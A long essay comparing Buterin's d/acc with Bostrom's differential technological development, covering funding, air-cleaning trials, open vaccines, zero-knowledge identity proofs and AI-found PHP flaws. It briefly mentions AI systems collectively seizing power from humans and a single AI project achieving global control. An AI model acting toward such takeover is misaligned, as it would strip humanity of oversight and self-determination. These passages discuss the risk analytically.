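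Bostrom's 2002 paper went much further. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a machine that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, and that other laboratories were close behind. In this scenario, it would be much easier to use the machine to make destructive self-copying devices than to make a defense against them. He wanted states to limit the use of such machines until defenses were ready, and to monitor compliance. They would first try to persuade any country that refused to join, then threaten it, and if necessary attack it. He suggested that they might compensate its people afterward, since most of them would be largely blameless.

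The plan is alarming, and a mistaken estimate of the danger could start a needless war. But it covers a case that d/acc mostly leaves out, in which an attack becomes possible before the defense is ready and the people building the defense can't catch up in time. Delay doesn't always require force. Nielsen points out that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, including asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, even when profitable industries depended on them.

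### Safer versions and replacements

The 2022 paper gives two other categories the same standing as defense: safety technologies, which modify a risky technology, and substitute technologies, which replace it. Buterin's four domains have no separate place for either. Sandberg gives examples of both from biology. Researchers have proposed vaccines carried by a live virus that would spread by themselves among wild animals. A virus-free delivery method might protect the animals with less risk, and would be a substitute technology. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens could also build deliberate weaknesses into them, which would be a safety technology.

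The largest omission is AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Alignment modifies the risky technology itself. Sandberg considers it a very clear case for differential development, because a powerful AI could be disastrous if it arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. Buterin mentions alignment research in *My techno-optimism* mainly to note that it lacks economic incentives.

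Buterin still recommends some safety technologies and substitutes. He has long favored solar power, and he asks developers to make AI tools that work closely with people instead of AI that acts independently, which is a substitute though he doesn't call it that. D/acc mainly drops the prompt to look for such options. Someone who starts by asking how to defend against a technology may never ask whether a less dangerous one could provide the same benefit.

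### Survival as one goal among several

Bostrom proposed maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who follows it will usually prefer a small reduction in extinction risk to a large improvement in everyday life. Bostrom wanted the rule to keep people from spending their efforts on projects that mostly make them feel good.

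Sandbrink and colleagues had already loosened the priority on existential risk before Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism*, by applying the principle to whatever specific risk a government or funder wants to reduce. *My techno-optimism* goes further by counting freedom as a goal in its own right and including lesser dangers, such as spam and fraud. Buterin argues that d/acc makes sense even if fears about AI turn out largely unfounded. That makes it easier to accept for people who find talk of extinction far-fetched, but harder to use for setting priorities. A funder choosing between a scam detector and a vaccine factory could compare them using maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. That test is clear, if debatable, whereas d/acc favors both projects and provides no way to weigh one against the other.

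Some of Buterin's concern for freedom would also count under maxipok. He fears a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, which fits Bostrom's definition of existential disaster because that definition includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects.

### One authority for the world

Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk a global public good and wanted an international framework to share its costs. In an appendix, he worried that unchecked competition might gradually favor ways of life that nobody values, because people who spent time on play or art would lose out to those who only worked and multiplied. He thought humanity might be able to prevent this only with a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and could contain many different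 groups and individuals.

Bostrom's 2014 book considered whether such power might emerge without an agreement. *superintelligence review* summarizes his argument that one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals globally, whatever they were.

Buterin opposes a single international body for building advanced AI because he expects it would easily become a minimal world government. He supports some forms of international cooperation, crediting the Montreal Protocol with saving the ozone layer and giving international bodies a part in his scheme for limiting computing power. But d/acc drops the hope that one institution could safely hold the final say, and with it Bostrom's remedy for races that no participant can leave on its own.

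### Removing one element at a time

Buterin defends the combination in *d/acc* by taking away defense, decentralization and acceleration in turn and describing what would go wrong.

If power is spread among many people without defense, attacking remains easy. Buterin expects such a world to face a constant risk of catastrophe until somebody offers protection and stays in charge permanently, so decentralization would bring about its own end. He adds that spreading AI among many owners does nothing to stop AI systems as a group from taking power from humans as a group.

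"Decentralized AI" is a real example of this variant. Its supporters want many people and companies to control AI models and computing power, so that nobody has a monopoly. Buterin thinks they pay too little attention to defense, but he hasn't excluded them. He helped organize a day of talks at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, in autumn 2024, and the program note, *d/acc Discovery Day*, lists decentralized AI as a theme alongside pandemic prevention and physical resilience. Some decentralized AI fits d/acc well, such as a model that runs on a person's own laptop and warns them about scams, but a freely available model that could guide anyone through making a pathogen would be just as decentralized and would make everybody less safe.

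Without decentralization, people depend on a central authority that may itself cause the danger. Buterin's evidence comes from covid. He says that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that compulsory distancing and vaccination produced a lasting political backlash. The delay over airborne spread is a good example of a central body spreading its own mistake, but the origin of the virus is still disputed. The backlash shows that coercion has drawbacks, but not that voluntary measures would have saved more lives. Governments also paid for much of the vaccine effort that Buterin admires.

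The best-known variant that leaves decentralization optional is def/acc, a label for building companies around defensive technology. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a program for such companies at Entrepreneur First, the startup investor he co-founded. He says societies can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it, or by building better defenses. He calls the second "close to a free lunch" and recommends Buterin's essay.

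But Clifford does not require companies to spread power. He would welcome better missile defense, and he asks what tools governments will need against terrorists with powerful cyber weapons. He also asks what technologies could preserve human agency, so companies in his program can address Buterin's concerns but don't have to. Clifford later described the program on his website as one for founders who want a future with powerful AI to go well. That aim is narrower than the one in the 2024 announcement, which also covered pandemics and nuclear war.

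A def/acc company can do a lot of good without decentralizing anything, for example by selling banks better protection against fraud. Buterin's warning applies to a whole society that gets its safety from such companies, since hundreds of useful products could still leave everybody dependent on a few suppliers and the governments that direct them.

Buterin argues that delaying technology sacrifices enormous benefits and is unstable, because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat gets ahead. He grants that slowing down sometimes works, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but says that such strategies "cannot work forever". This is a good argument against trying to stop technology permanently, but a poor one against Bostrom's use of delay, which only has to last until the defenses are ready. Buterin himself argues in the same essay that one or two extra years at a critical moment could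 be extremely valuable.

### Who pays?

Somebody has to pay for the technologies people choose to develop. Nielsen points out that Buterin never says how markets should change, and doubts that an appeal to values is compelling enough without such changes. For example, the makers of the covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, presumably because investors would then put more money into the next vaccine. In later notes, he says the general task is to align the values and institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technological development. He has no complete answer either, but he raises the idea of taxing AI in response to the harm it does.

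Culture alone may not sustain the selection that d/acc requires. Supporters have to keep choosing defensive projects and admiring others who do the same, and later generations would have to do so long after Buterin and the first supporters are dead. Some cultures have lasted that long, including religions for millennia and markets for centuries, but markets also pay people to take part. If future engineers can earn far more from offensive technology, admiration for defenders may not deter them. Sandberg agrees that shared visions can motivate people, but concludes from the history of green technology that they are rarely strong enough on their own. Buterin's example of solar panels supports this, since concern about the climate worked partly by bringing in money.

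Venture capital can pay for some defenses. When Clifford announced his program, Entrepreneur First offered founders living expenses for 12 weeks, after which the investor could put in $125,000 for 8 percent of the company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. This kind of funding suits products that customers will buy, such as security software, much better than it suits clean air in public places, which benefits everyone in the building whether or not they pay.

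Open source makes the problem harder. Buterin admits in *d/acc* that minimizing central points of control makes many ordinary business models difficult to use. A company can't easily charge much for a vaccine if anyone may copy the recipe, so his preference for openness conflicts with Nielsen's wish for larger profits. According to Buterin, the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were proprietary as of early 2025.

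His answer is to fund public goods without depending on a central planner. The simplest example so far is Balvi, which makes grants for work against airborne disease. It was funded by a large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021, and has supported air filters, cheap tests, masks, vaccines and research into germ-killing ultraviolet light. A fund like this can take chances on unusual projects, but a windfall isn't a source of money that anyone can plan to repeat.

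*Quadratic funding*, which Gitcoin Grants uses to divide its pool of money, sets each project's total at the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the roots sum to 100 and the project is due $10,000, but if one person gives $100, the root is 10 and the project is due only $100. When the pool is too small to pay every total, the organizers scale the payments down. The formula rewards broad support over wealth, but Buterin accepts the common criticism that it turns into a popularity contest. Projects spend their time campaigning, and software that works unnoticed in the background gets little money. The formula also doesn't favor defense. Buterin remarks in *My techno-optimism* that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war.

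Retroactive funding pays for work that has already proved useful. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, leaves these funding decisions to a fairly small group of expert judges. This makes popularity matter less, but gives an advantage to people who know the judges.

*Deep funding*, Buterin's own more recent attempt, gives the judges easier questions. People are bad at valuing large things. In a well-known study, respondents offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Deep funding therefore has jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Their answers form a map of which projects depend on which. Suppose a popular air-quality app earns $100,000, and the map gives 40 percent of the credit to a sensor program and a quarter of that program's credit to an obscure piece of code that it relies on. The code's author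 would receive $10,000. Jurors can answer only a small random sample of the questions, so anyone may enter an AI model to fill in the rest, and the organizers combine the models in whatever proportions best match the jurors' answers.

This is a clever way to find neglected contributors, and it gives any one juror or AI company less influence. But all of these methods divide up money that somebody has already provided, so they could make a d/acc budget fairer and less wasteful but not larger. Legal liability, which Buterin proposed for AI in the same essay, comes closer to what Nielsen asked for, because it would give companies a financial reason to buy better security.

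More than a year later, Gitcoin co-founder Kevin Owocki still thought that "d/acc has a funding problem" (*The d/acc Ecosystem*, 2026). He says that nobody has mapped the field thoroughly, checked which projects are as defensive as they claim, or built a system to direct money to the best of them. He proposes that reviewers ask whether a product will work, remain defensive if it succeeds, and support itself financially. Venture capital would then fund profitable software, and philanthropy would fund research and open standards.

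Owocki warns that a defensive technology with a single funder is fragile in the way d/acc is meant to prevent. Yet he wants the Ethereum community to be the main funder and one organization to check the projects, bring the investors together and become the "central coordination point". Anyone who distributes large sums for d/acc will face a similar problem, because whoever checks the projects gains power over them. Governments have far more money than Ethereum, and Buterin expected them to pay when he put a price on cleaner air and similar measures in his 2024 interview.

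## How would physical and biological defenses work without central control?

Cleaner air is a form of biological defense, one of the four domains into which Buterin divides defensive technology. In *My techno-optimism*, he separates the world of atoms from the world of bits, then divides atoms by scale. Physical defense covers large things, such as power supplies and missile shields. Biological defense covers small things, and he expects to add nanotechnology to it later. He divides bits into cyber and information defense, according to how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. The domains depend on one another. For example, refrigerating vaccines requires electricity.

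### Power, food and communications

Buterin puts resilient infrastructure ahead of missile shields because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts would. Solar panels and a battery can run a water pump during a blackout, and a satellite dish can connect a town after an attacker cuts its cables, as Buterin says Starlink did in Ukraine. A battery also helps after a flood or a cyberattack on the grid, whereas a missile interceptor protects against one kind of attack.

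Research on nuclear winter supports Buterin's claim that most victims of a nuclear war would survive the explosions and die later, but it identifies a different main cause, failed harvests. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues modeled what would happen if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and harvests failed for years. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, compared with about 360 million killed directly. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, so broken supply chains contribute to the famine in their model. Some modelers expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, which would make the famine smaller.

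If Xia and colleagues are roughly right, local self-sufficiency is a poor remedy for this disaster. A village garden would fail in the same cold as a commercial farm, and solar panels would produce less under a darkened sky. Stored food would help, and so would imports from the few places where crops still grew, but importing would require working ports and governments willing to export. Local supplies are much better suited to a disaster that cuts a region off without ruining its harvest.

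Local power does not make anyone fully independent, because most of the world's solar panels come from factories in China. But a panel can work for decades after it arrives, while a diesel generator needs more fuel every few days, so the owner of a panel can survive a long break in trade.

Buterin extends the argument to settlements on other planets, which could preserve humanity if something terrible happened on Earth. He argues that even if nobody ever lives on Mars, the techniques for living there without outside supplies could make communities on Earth more resilient. He warns in the same essay that even Mars might not be safe from a hostile superintelligence.

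### From outbreak to vaccine in a month

Buterin's plans for biology are more detailed, and he has paid for some of the work through his fund Balvi. He expects more pandemics because cities are growing denser, people are flying more, factory farms breed new strains of influenza, and the tools for altering germs keep improving.

Buterin wants automatic monitoring to detect a new disease soon after it appears. Clean indoor air would slow its spread, and people could use cheap tests to check whether they had caught it. Within a month, people around the world would have a vaccine that local laboratories could make from a public recipe. They could take it as a nose spray or inhale it as a mist, so they wouldn't need an injection or a nurse. He hopes this system would make compulsory measures unnecessary.

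*d/acc* describes how such defenses might work in 2042. Scientists publish the genetic sequence of a new virus, and by the next day a software update allows pocket air testers to detect it. At first, most people take no action and rely on filters and ventilation. Later, about 60 percent of them put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months. A vaccine recipe is due within weeks, but Buterin credits clean air and voluntary caution. The pocket tester is probably the most speculative part. PCR tests, for example, recognize a virus with chemicals matched to its genes, and a software update can't supply those.

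Sewage is useful for detecting outbreaks because many infected people shed traces of a virus into it, and one sample can cover a whole district without identifying anybody. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage although no doctor there had reported a case of paralysis. But they already knew to look for poliovirus. To notice an unknown virus, a laboratory has to sequence much of the genetic material in a sample and recognize that something in it is new and dangerous. EPIWATCH, a project that Balvi has supported, searches publicly available information for signs of epidemics instead. Either method only gives a warning. In London, the public health service responded by offering a polio booster to every child aged one to nine.

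### How filters and ultraviolet light clean the air

An infected person breathes out tiny particles that carry the virus, and the smallest can float for hours. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter draws air through a dense mat of fibers that traps them. In a room where the air mixes well, the level of virus settles at *E* ÷ (*λV*), where *E* is the amount people breathe out per hour, *V* is the volume of the room, and *λ* is how many times per hour ventilation and filters clear that volume. If open windows clear the air twice an hour and a filter does the same, *λ* rises from 2 to 4 and the level of virus halves. Halving it again would take another four clearances an hour, and each further halving takes twice as many added clearances as the last. Filters do little for two people talking face to face, because the virus can pass between them before it reaches the filter.

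Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the virus in the air instead of removing it. Conventional lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or point them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers, and barely penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin, so the lamps can shine across a room with people in it. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier laboratory work in which far-UVC disinfected air as well as 35 to 184 air changes an hour would have. A portable filter on a quiet setting may provide one or two.

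Kristensen and colleagues cite studies that found far-UVC safe for skin and eyes within regulatory exposure limits, and they designed their own installation around a limit of 23 millijoules per square centimeter a day. They were less sure about ozone, a gas that the lamps can produce and that irritates the lungs. In their preliminary measurements, ozone levels were too low for the instrument to detect, but most earlier evidence came from small, empty rooms, so they began a fuller study in occupied buildings. They also collected questionnaires about harms but discarded them because the answers were of such poor quality. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about burns than about breathing the air under the lamps for years.

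### When does an outbreak shrink?

The basic reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. An outbreak grows if the actual average is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Buterin says only that 60 percent compliance was enough in his 2042 story, so the other figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose the basic reproduction number is 3 and cleaner air halves it to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then cut the number they would infect by 60 percent, average transmission falls to 64 percent of what it was (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), and the reproduction number falls to 0.96 (1.5 × 0.64). A hundred cases lead to 96, then to about 92, so the outbreak shrinks.

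Without cleaner air, the same precautions would leave the number at 3 × 0.64, or 1.92. Even if everyone took them, it would be 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing. This is a strong argument for Buterin's approach, since without clean air a government would have to demand much more of people than wearing masks and staying home when sick.

If 55 percent of people took precautions instead of 60, however, the reproduction number would be just above 1, and cases would grow. Even a value of 0.96 would end the outbreak much more slowly than Buterin imagines. With five days between one infection and the next, cases would take about 12 weeks to halve. For cases to fall by 99 percent in two months, the number would have to be about 0.68.

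The example also assumes that people mix evenly, that those who take precautions have as many contacts as those who don't, and that nobody relaxes as cases fall. It ignores immunity, which would help, and mutation, which could make things worse. The most doubtful assumption is that cleaner air halves transmission everywhere, including at home. If half of all infections happened in places without cleaner air, halving the rest would only reduce the reproduction number from 3 to 2.25, and the precautions would lower it to 1.44. With 60 percent of people taking precautions, cleaner air has to prevent about 48 percent of all transmission for the outbreak to shrink.

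### What happened in real buildings

Trials in occupied buildings have not shown an effect of that size. The largest, reported in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned English care homes to use portable HEPA filters for a winter or to carry on as usual. The main comparison covered 1,158 residents in 91 homes. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections over the winter, compared with 1.04 for the others. The adjusted ratio was 0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.33, so the data are consistent with anything from a 36 percent fall to a 33 percent rise.

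Hay and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a 50 percent reduction, the same reduction assumed in the example. They could not rule out a smaller benefit, such as 25 percent. Staff reported that a typical resident's filter was on for 97 percent of days, so neglect doesn't explain the result. But the filters were weak. In the bedrooms they ran on their quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic meters of air an hour, less than two air changes an hour in a room of 36 cubic meters. Hay and colleagues doubted that residents would have accepted the noise and cold draft of stronger filters.

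A smaller Australian trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, had a more hopeful but inconclusive result. Each of the 135 residents spent time with and without a HEPA filter in their room. With the filter, 25 percent caught a respiratory infection, and without it 34 percent did, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Conventional ultraviolet light has done about as well. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass et al., 2025) tested it in corridors, dining rooms and other shared areas of four Australian care facilities. Over 110 weeks, the researchers switched the light on in some zones and off in others, then swapped them. The infection rate was 9 percent lower with the light on, but the confidence interval ran from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. An analysis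 of the long-term trend, added because the study ran longer than planned, found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 percent. Michael Klompas, a medical researcher at Harvard, wrote in a commentary quoted by Facilities Dive that the available data on air cleaning "show a limited impact on preventing infections".

The largest reported reductions in infections come from the study with the weakest design. Kristensen and colleagues compared ten Danish care homes without far-UVC to one with lamps in its common rooms and another with lamps in both common rooms and residents' rooms. They did not assign the homes at random. Hospital-treated infections were 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms. In the home with lamps in both places, they were 31 percent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the lamps were responsible, the home with more of them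 should have done at least as well. The home with the better result also cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern suggests bias or chance and call for a randomized trial. Their listed affiliations include the lamps' manufacturer.

A Canadian trial should provide a better test. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to randomize care homes to far-UVC or placebo lights. Research Nova Scotia (2023), a provincial research funder, added C$1.1 million, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for PRiVII lists the trial as completed. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for another randomized trial of ultraviolet devices in French nursing homes.

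In schools, too, cleaner air has not been clearly shown to improve health. Julin, Elgersma and colleagues (2026), in *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control*, tested purifiers in three Norwegian classrooms and found that portable ones cut fine particles by 29 percent. They also describe an Italian trial in which absences were 12.5 percent lower with purifiers, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (2026), a study of American schools, found no measurable overall benefit for attendance or academic results.

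These trials may underestimate what clean air could do if it were everywhere. A care home resident can catch a virus from a nurse who picked it up on a bus, and a filter in the resident's bedroom doesn't clean the air on the bus. If buses, shops and offices all had clean air, fewer nurses would bring the virus to work. Trials of single buildings can't measure that benefit. But even at the favorable end of the confidence intervals, the reduction is 36 percent for the English filters and 23 percent for the Australian lamps, both well short of the 48 percent required in the example. Buterin's claim that better air would "drastically reduce the rate of spread" is therefore still unproven, and it depends heavily on whether far-UVC works as well in busy rooms as it does in laboratories.

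### Tests on site

Testing has better trial evidence, but for a smaller goal than ending a pandemic. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* describes a trial in 20 Toronto nursing homes with 3,963 beds. Some homes, chosen at random, used their own PCR machine during the 2024–25 virus season, while the others continued with usual testing, which can take several days. According to the University of Toronto's *On-site rapid testing leads to decrease in ER visits*, homes with a machine sent fewer residents to the emergency department.

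This is close to what d/acc recommends, since people can get results without waiting for a distant laboratory. But trained staff ran these tests in institutions that already had a duty to look after the residents. A cheap home test doesn't make it easier for someone who tests positive to decide whether to stay home and lose a day's pay.

### An open vaccine reaches its first volunteers

PopVax, an Indian company that Balvi helped to fund, has taken an open vaccine into human trials. Its founder, Soham Sankaran, reports in *PopVax Goes Clinical* (2026) that the first two volunteers received its covid vaccine in Melbourne on 31 August 2026. By 6 October, 14 of a planned 36 volunteers had received a dose, with no serious adverse events.

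The vaccine contains messenger RNA, which causes the body's own cells to make a protein. Copies of the protein assemble into a ball that displays many copies of a piece of the coronavirus, and the immune system responds more strongly to the ball than to the piece alone. Sankaran says that in mice, an early version produced more than 20 times as many neutralizing antibodies as the same dose of the RNA sequence from an approved covid vaccine. Factories normally make such virus-like particles in living cells and then purify them, and Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus can take four years to make. Because the patient's body makes the particles in PopVax's approach, the company can produce a batch of vaccine in a week.

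A week fits easily into Buterin's one-month schedule, but production is only one step. Sankaran waited five years between the original idea and the first dose. The current trial will show whether the vaccine is safe enough to continue testing and what immune response it produces, but with only 36 healthy adults, it can't show whether the vaccine prevents disease or has rare side effects. Larger trials usually take many months. Regulators let influenza vaccine makers update their product each year without repeating all the trials, and a proven RNA vaccine might get similar treatment. With a regulator's consent, a month is conceivable for a new version of an established vaccine, but not for an entirely new one.

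PopVax plans to publish its design and manufacturing methods after the trial. Hilda Bastian (2026), who tracks new covid vaccines, reports in *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax* that PopVax has also promised not to enforce its intellectual property against anyone who uses the design and methods for vaccines against betacoronaviruses, the group that includes the covid virus. That could help other manufacturers a great deal, but it would not let "any modern medical facility" make the vaccine, as in Buterin's 2042 story, because PopVax spent more than four years building its own production process and developing the fatty particles that carry the RNA.

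Its vaccine also still has to be injected. A nose spray would suit Buterin's plan better, and Bastian describes one from the American company Castlevax. In a 35-person trial, some of those who took it through the nose showed signs of immunity in the nose, but the results were inconsistent and the trial was too small to be conclusive. A 200-person trial had finished recruiting by July 2026.

Before the Melbourne trial began, Buterin cited PopVax's vaccine as a real-world example of d/acc, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. The vaccine shows what a small fund can start when ordinary investors refuse, as Indian investors did here. It is too early to call it a defense, since nobody yet knows whether it protects people. RaDVaC, another open vaccine project that Balvi has supported, also aims to let others make vaccines from a published design.

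### Who pays and who decides?

Public money still funds much of this work. Bastian reports that PopVax had won support from an American government program for new covid vaccines, which the next administration apparently canceled. South Korea is funding an RNA vaccine because it wants to make its own, though the developer does not expect to seek approval until 2029. CEPI (2026), an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, is giving an American company up to $9.7 million to test a rapid-response vaccine technology in an early-stage human trial. These projects could make vaccine production less concentrated, but governments and large funders choose which of them go ahead.

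Somebody also has to pay for clean air, and since most of the benefit goes to other people, many shopkeepers will reasonably decide not to buy a filter. The cost is small for a government but noticeable for a single business. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years. They estimate that equipping every care home in England could cost £154 million, and advise against doing so on the current evidence.

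Balvi took its inspiration for cleaner air from the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water. The comparison supports Buterin's belief that good infrastructure can replace much coercion, since people with safe taps don't need an official to tell them to boil their water. But in London, a public board built the sewers and ratepayers had to pay for them, so the engineers didn't rely on each household to buy its own filter.

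If far-UVC or better filters prove effective, building codes could require clean air as they already require fire exits. The requirement would apply to owners when they build or renovate, and it wouldn't restrict people's movement. This is a much lighter burden than a lockdown, but it is still a mandate, and someone would have to inspect the buildings.

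## How would cyber and information defenses work?

Buterin treats information defense separately from cyber defense because people often disagree about who is attacking whom online, whereas almost everyone agrees that the virus is the threat in an epidemic.

People can easily agree that a hacker who empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet is an attacker. They may disagree when the owner sends the money willingly because a website promised to double it. The wallet worked as designed, and the website's operator may insist that the customer took a known risk. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin treats scams as an intermediate case, more subjective than hacking but less so than a controversial public event. For example, if a newspaper reports that police fired on a peaceful crowd and the government replies that the crowd was armed, each can accuse the other of deceiving the public.

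Programmers can write a rule against theft in advance, such as one that lets only the holder of a key spend the money, but no such rule can settle whether a news story is true, because somebody has to find out what happened. Buterin therefore thinks information defense has to draw on the judgment of a large and sophisticated group of people. Scam protection needs some of that judgment too. The wallet company MetaMask keeps a database of scam sites and blocks its users from visiting them, and Buterin wants wallets or even browsers to include such protection by default. That would save many people from fraud but would also make a mistaken entry in the database much more damaging to an honest business.

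Even a break-in can count as defense or attack, depending on who is judging. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. Many people considered this a legitimate investigation, but defense lawyers in several countries saw it as an unlawful attack.

### Limiting and preventing break-ins

A sandbox restricts a program to the resources it needs. A photo editor that runs in a browser tab, for example, can't normally read the tax records on the same computer. Buterin considers the shift from installed programs to browser-based ones a large gain for security, although browsers have flaws too.

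Secure hardware stores a device's most valuable secrets separately. Many phones contain a chip that works like a second, much smaller computer. The phone can use the chip to approve a payment but can't read the chip's key, so the key can stay safe even if an intruder controls the rest of the phone. The intruder might still trick the owner into approving the wrong payment, and the owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

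Formal verification aims to remove flaws instead of containing them. A programmer specifies precisely what a program should do and writes a mathematical proof that the program does it. A computer then checks the proof. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) illustrates this with a function that adds two numbers. Tests can try only some pairs, but a short proof in the language Lean covers every pair of natural numbers.

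The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may omit something the programmer needs. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain everything in the original list.

### Proving citizenship without showing a passport

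Websites also have to decide which users to let in, and better security doesn't help with that. Buterin says the fight against spam has left a few large companies in control of most email, and that many sites now require logins or block people who use privacy tools. Some services exclude whole countries they consider untrustworthy. He hopes zero-knowledge proofs can keep out abusers without such gatekeepers.

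A game shows how someone can prove a statement without revealing anything else. Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that they differ. Ben hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she would be guessing and would be right 30 times in a row only about once in a billion attempts. After 30 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

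Buterin proposes using a modern form of such proofs, the ZK-SNARK, with digital passports. It packs the evidence into one short file that anyone can check, so the two sides don't need to exchange questions. A typical system would work as follows:

1. The government puts the holder's details on the passport's chip, including name, nationality, date of birth and photograph. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each set of details and signs the fingerprints with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the government can produce it.
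2. The holder's phone reads the chip. The details stay on the phone.
3. The phone produces a proof of several statements together: the details match fingerprints that a real government signed, the nationality is, say, Estonian, and the phone has correctly combined secret data with the website's name to produce a particular code.
4. The website checks the proof against the government's public key and stores the code. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same code and the website refuses. Another website receives a different code, so the two sites can't use the codes to link the accounts.

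The proof shows the website that the user is an Estonian citizen who has not registered before, without revealing the user's name, age or passport number. Without such a proof, the website would probably send users to an identity company that collects scans of their passports and vouches for them. That company could leak the scans, track its customers or turn some of them away. With the proof, the website can check users itself, using public information.

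This removes the identity company but not the government, which can still refuse a passport to a dissident or issue false ones to its agents. If the phone computes the code only from details the government already has, officials can compute it for every citizen and find out who owns which account. Adding a secret that only the user knows prevents this, but then the system needs a way to stop people from choosing a new secret and registering again. A signature also doesn't prove that the right person is holding the phone, since someone who copied the chip's data might be able to use it.

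People already use simpler versions. Zupass is an application that came out of Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro in 2023. It let residents prove they belonged there without revealing who they were, so they could vote anonymously in residents-only polls. Thousands of people later used it for tickets at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. Checking a conference ticket is much easier than running a national election, where a single flaw could let somebody forge untraceable votes.

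*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits found such a flaw in Miden, a system for running programs and producing zero-knowledge proofs that they ran correctly. The software failed to check one of its inputs, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. The auditors had spent six months preparing for the audit by having AI agents build the tools they needed. The agents' work also produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library were correct.

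### The PHP flaws

AI has also exposed weaknesses in software that people have relied on for decades. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the one that caused more trouble. PHP limits how much memory each request can use. If a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data in memory and later treat it as valid, which an attacker could exploit.

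One of PHP's developers had noticed signs of this problem in 2024, but nobody could show how to exploit it. Every proposed repair risked breaking existing software or creating a new weakness, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't settle on one, so the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Calif had some help from AI, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). People had already found the flaw, so the new research mattered mainly because it showed how dangerous it was.

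The repair took another ten weeks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. Several security companies also saw attempts before the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that, but the defenders lost their lead while writing and testing the repair.

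They also had trouble keeping the secret. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, which people kept sharing after Calif deleted it. The PHP Foundation also accuses Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the repair in advance, of publishing it too early. Anyone could then compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, while most website owners were still waiting for the repair.

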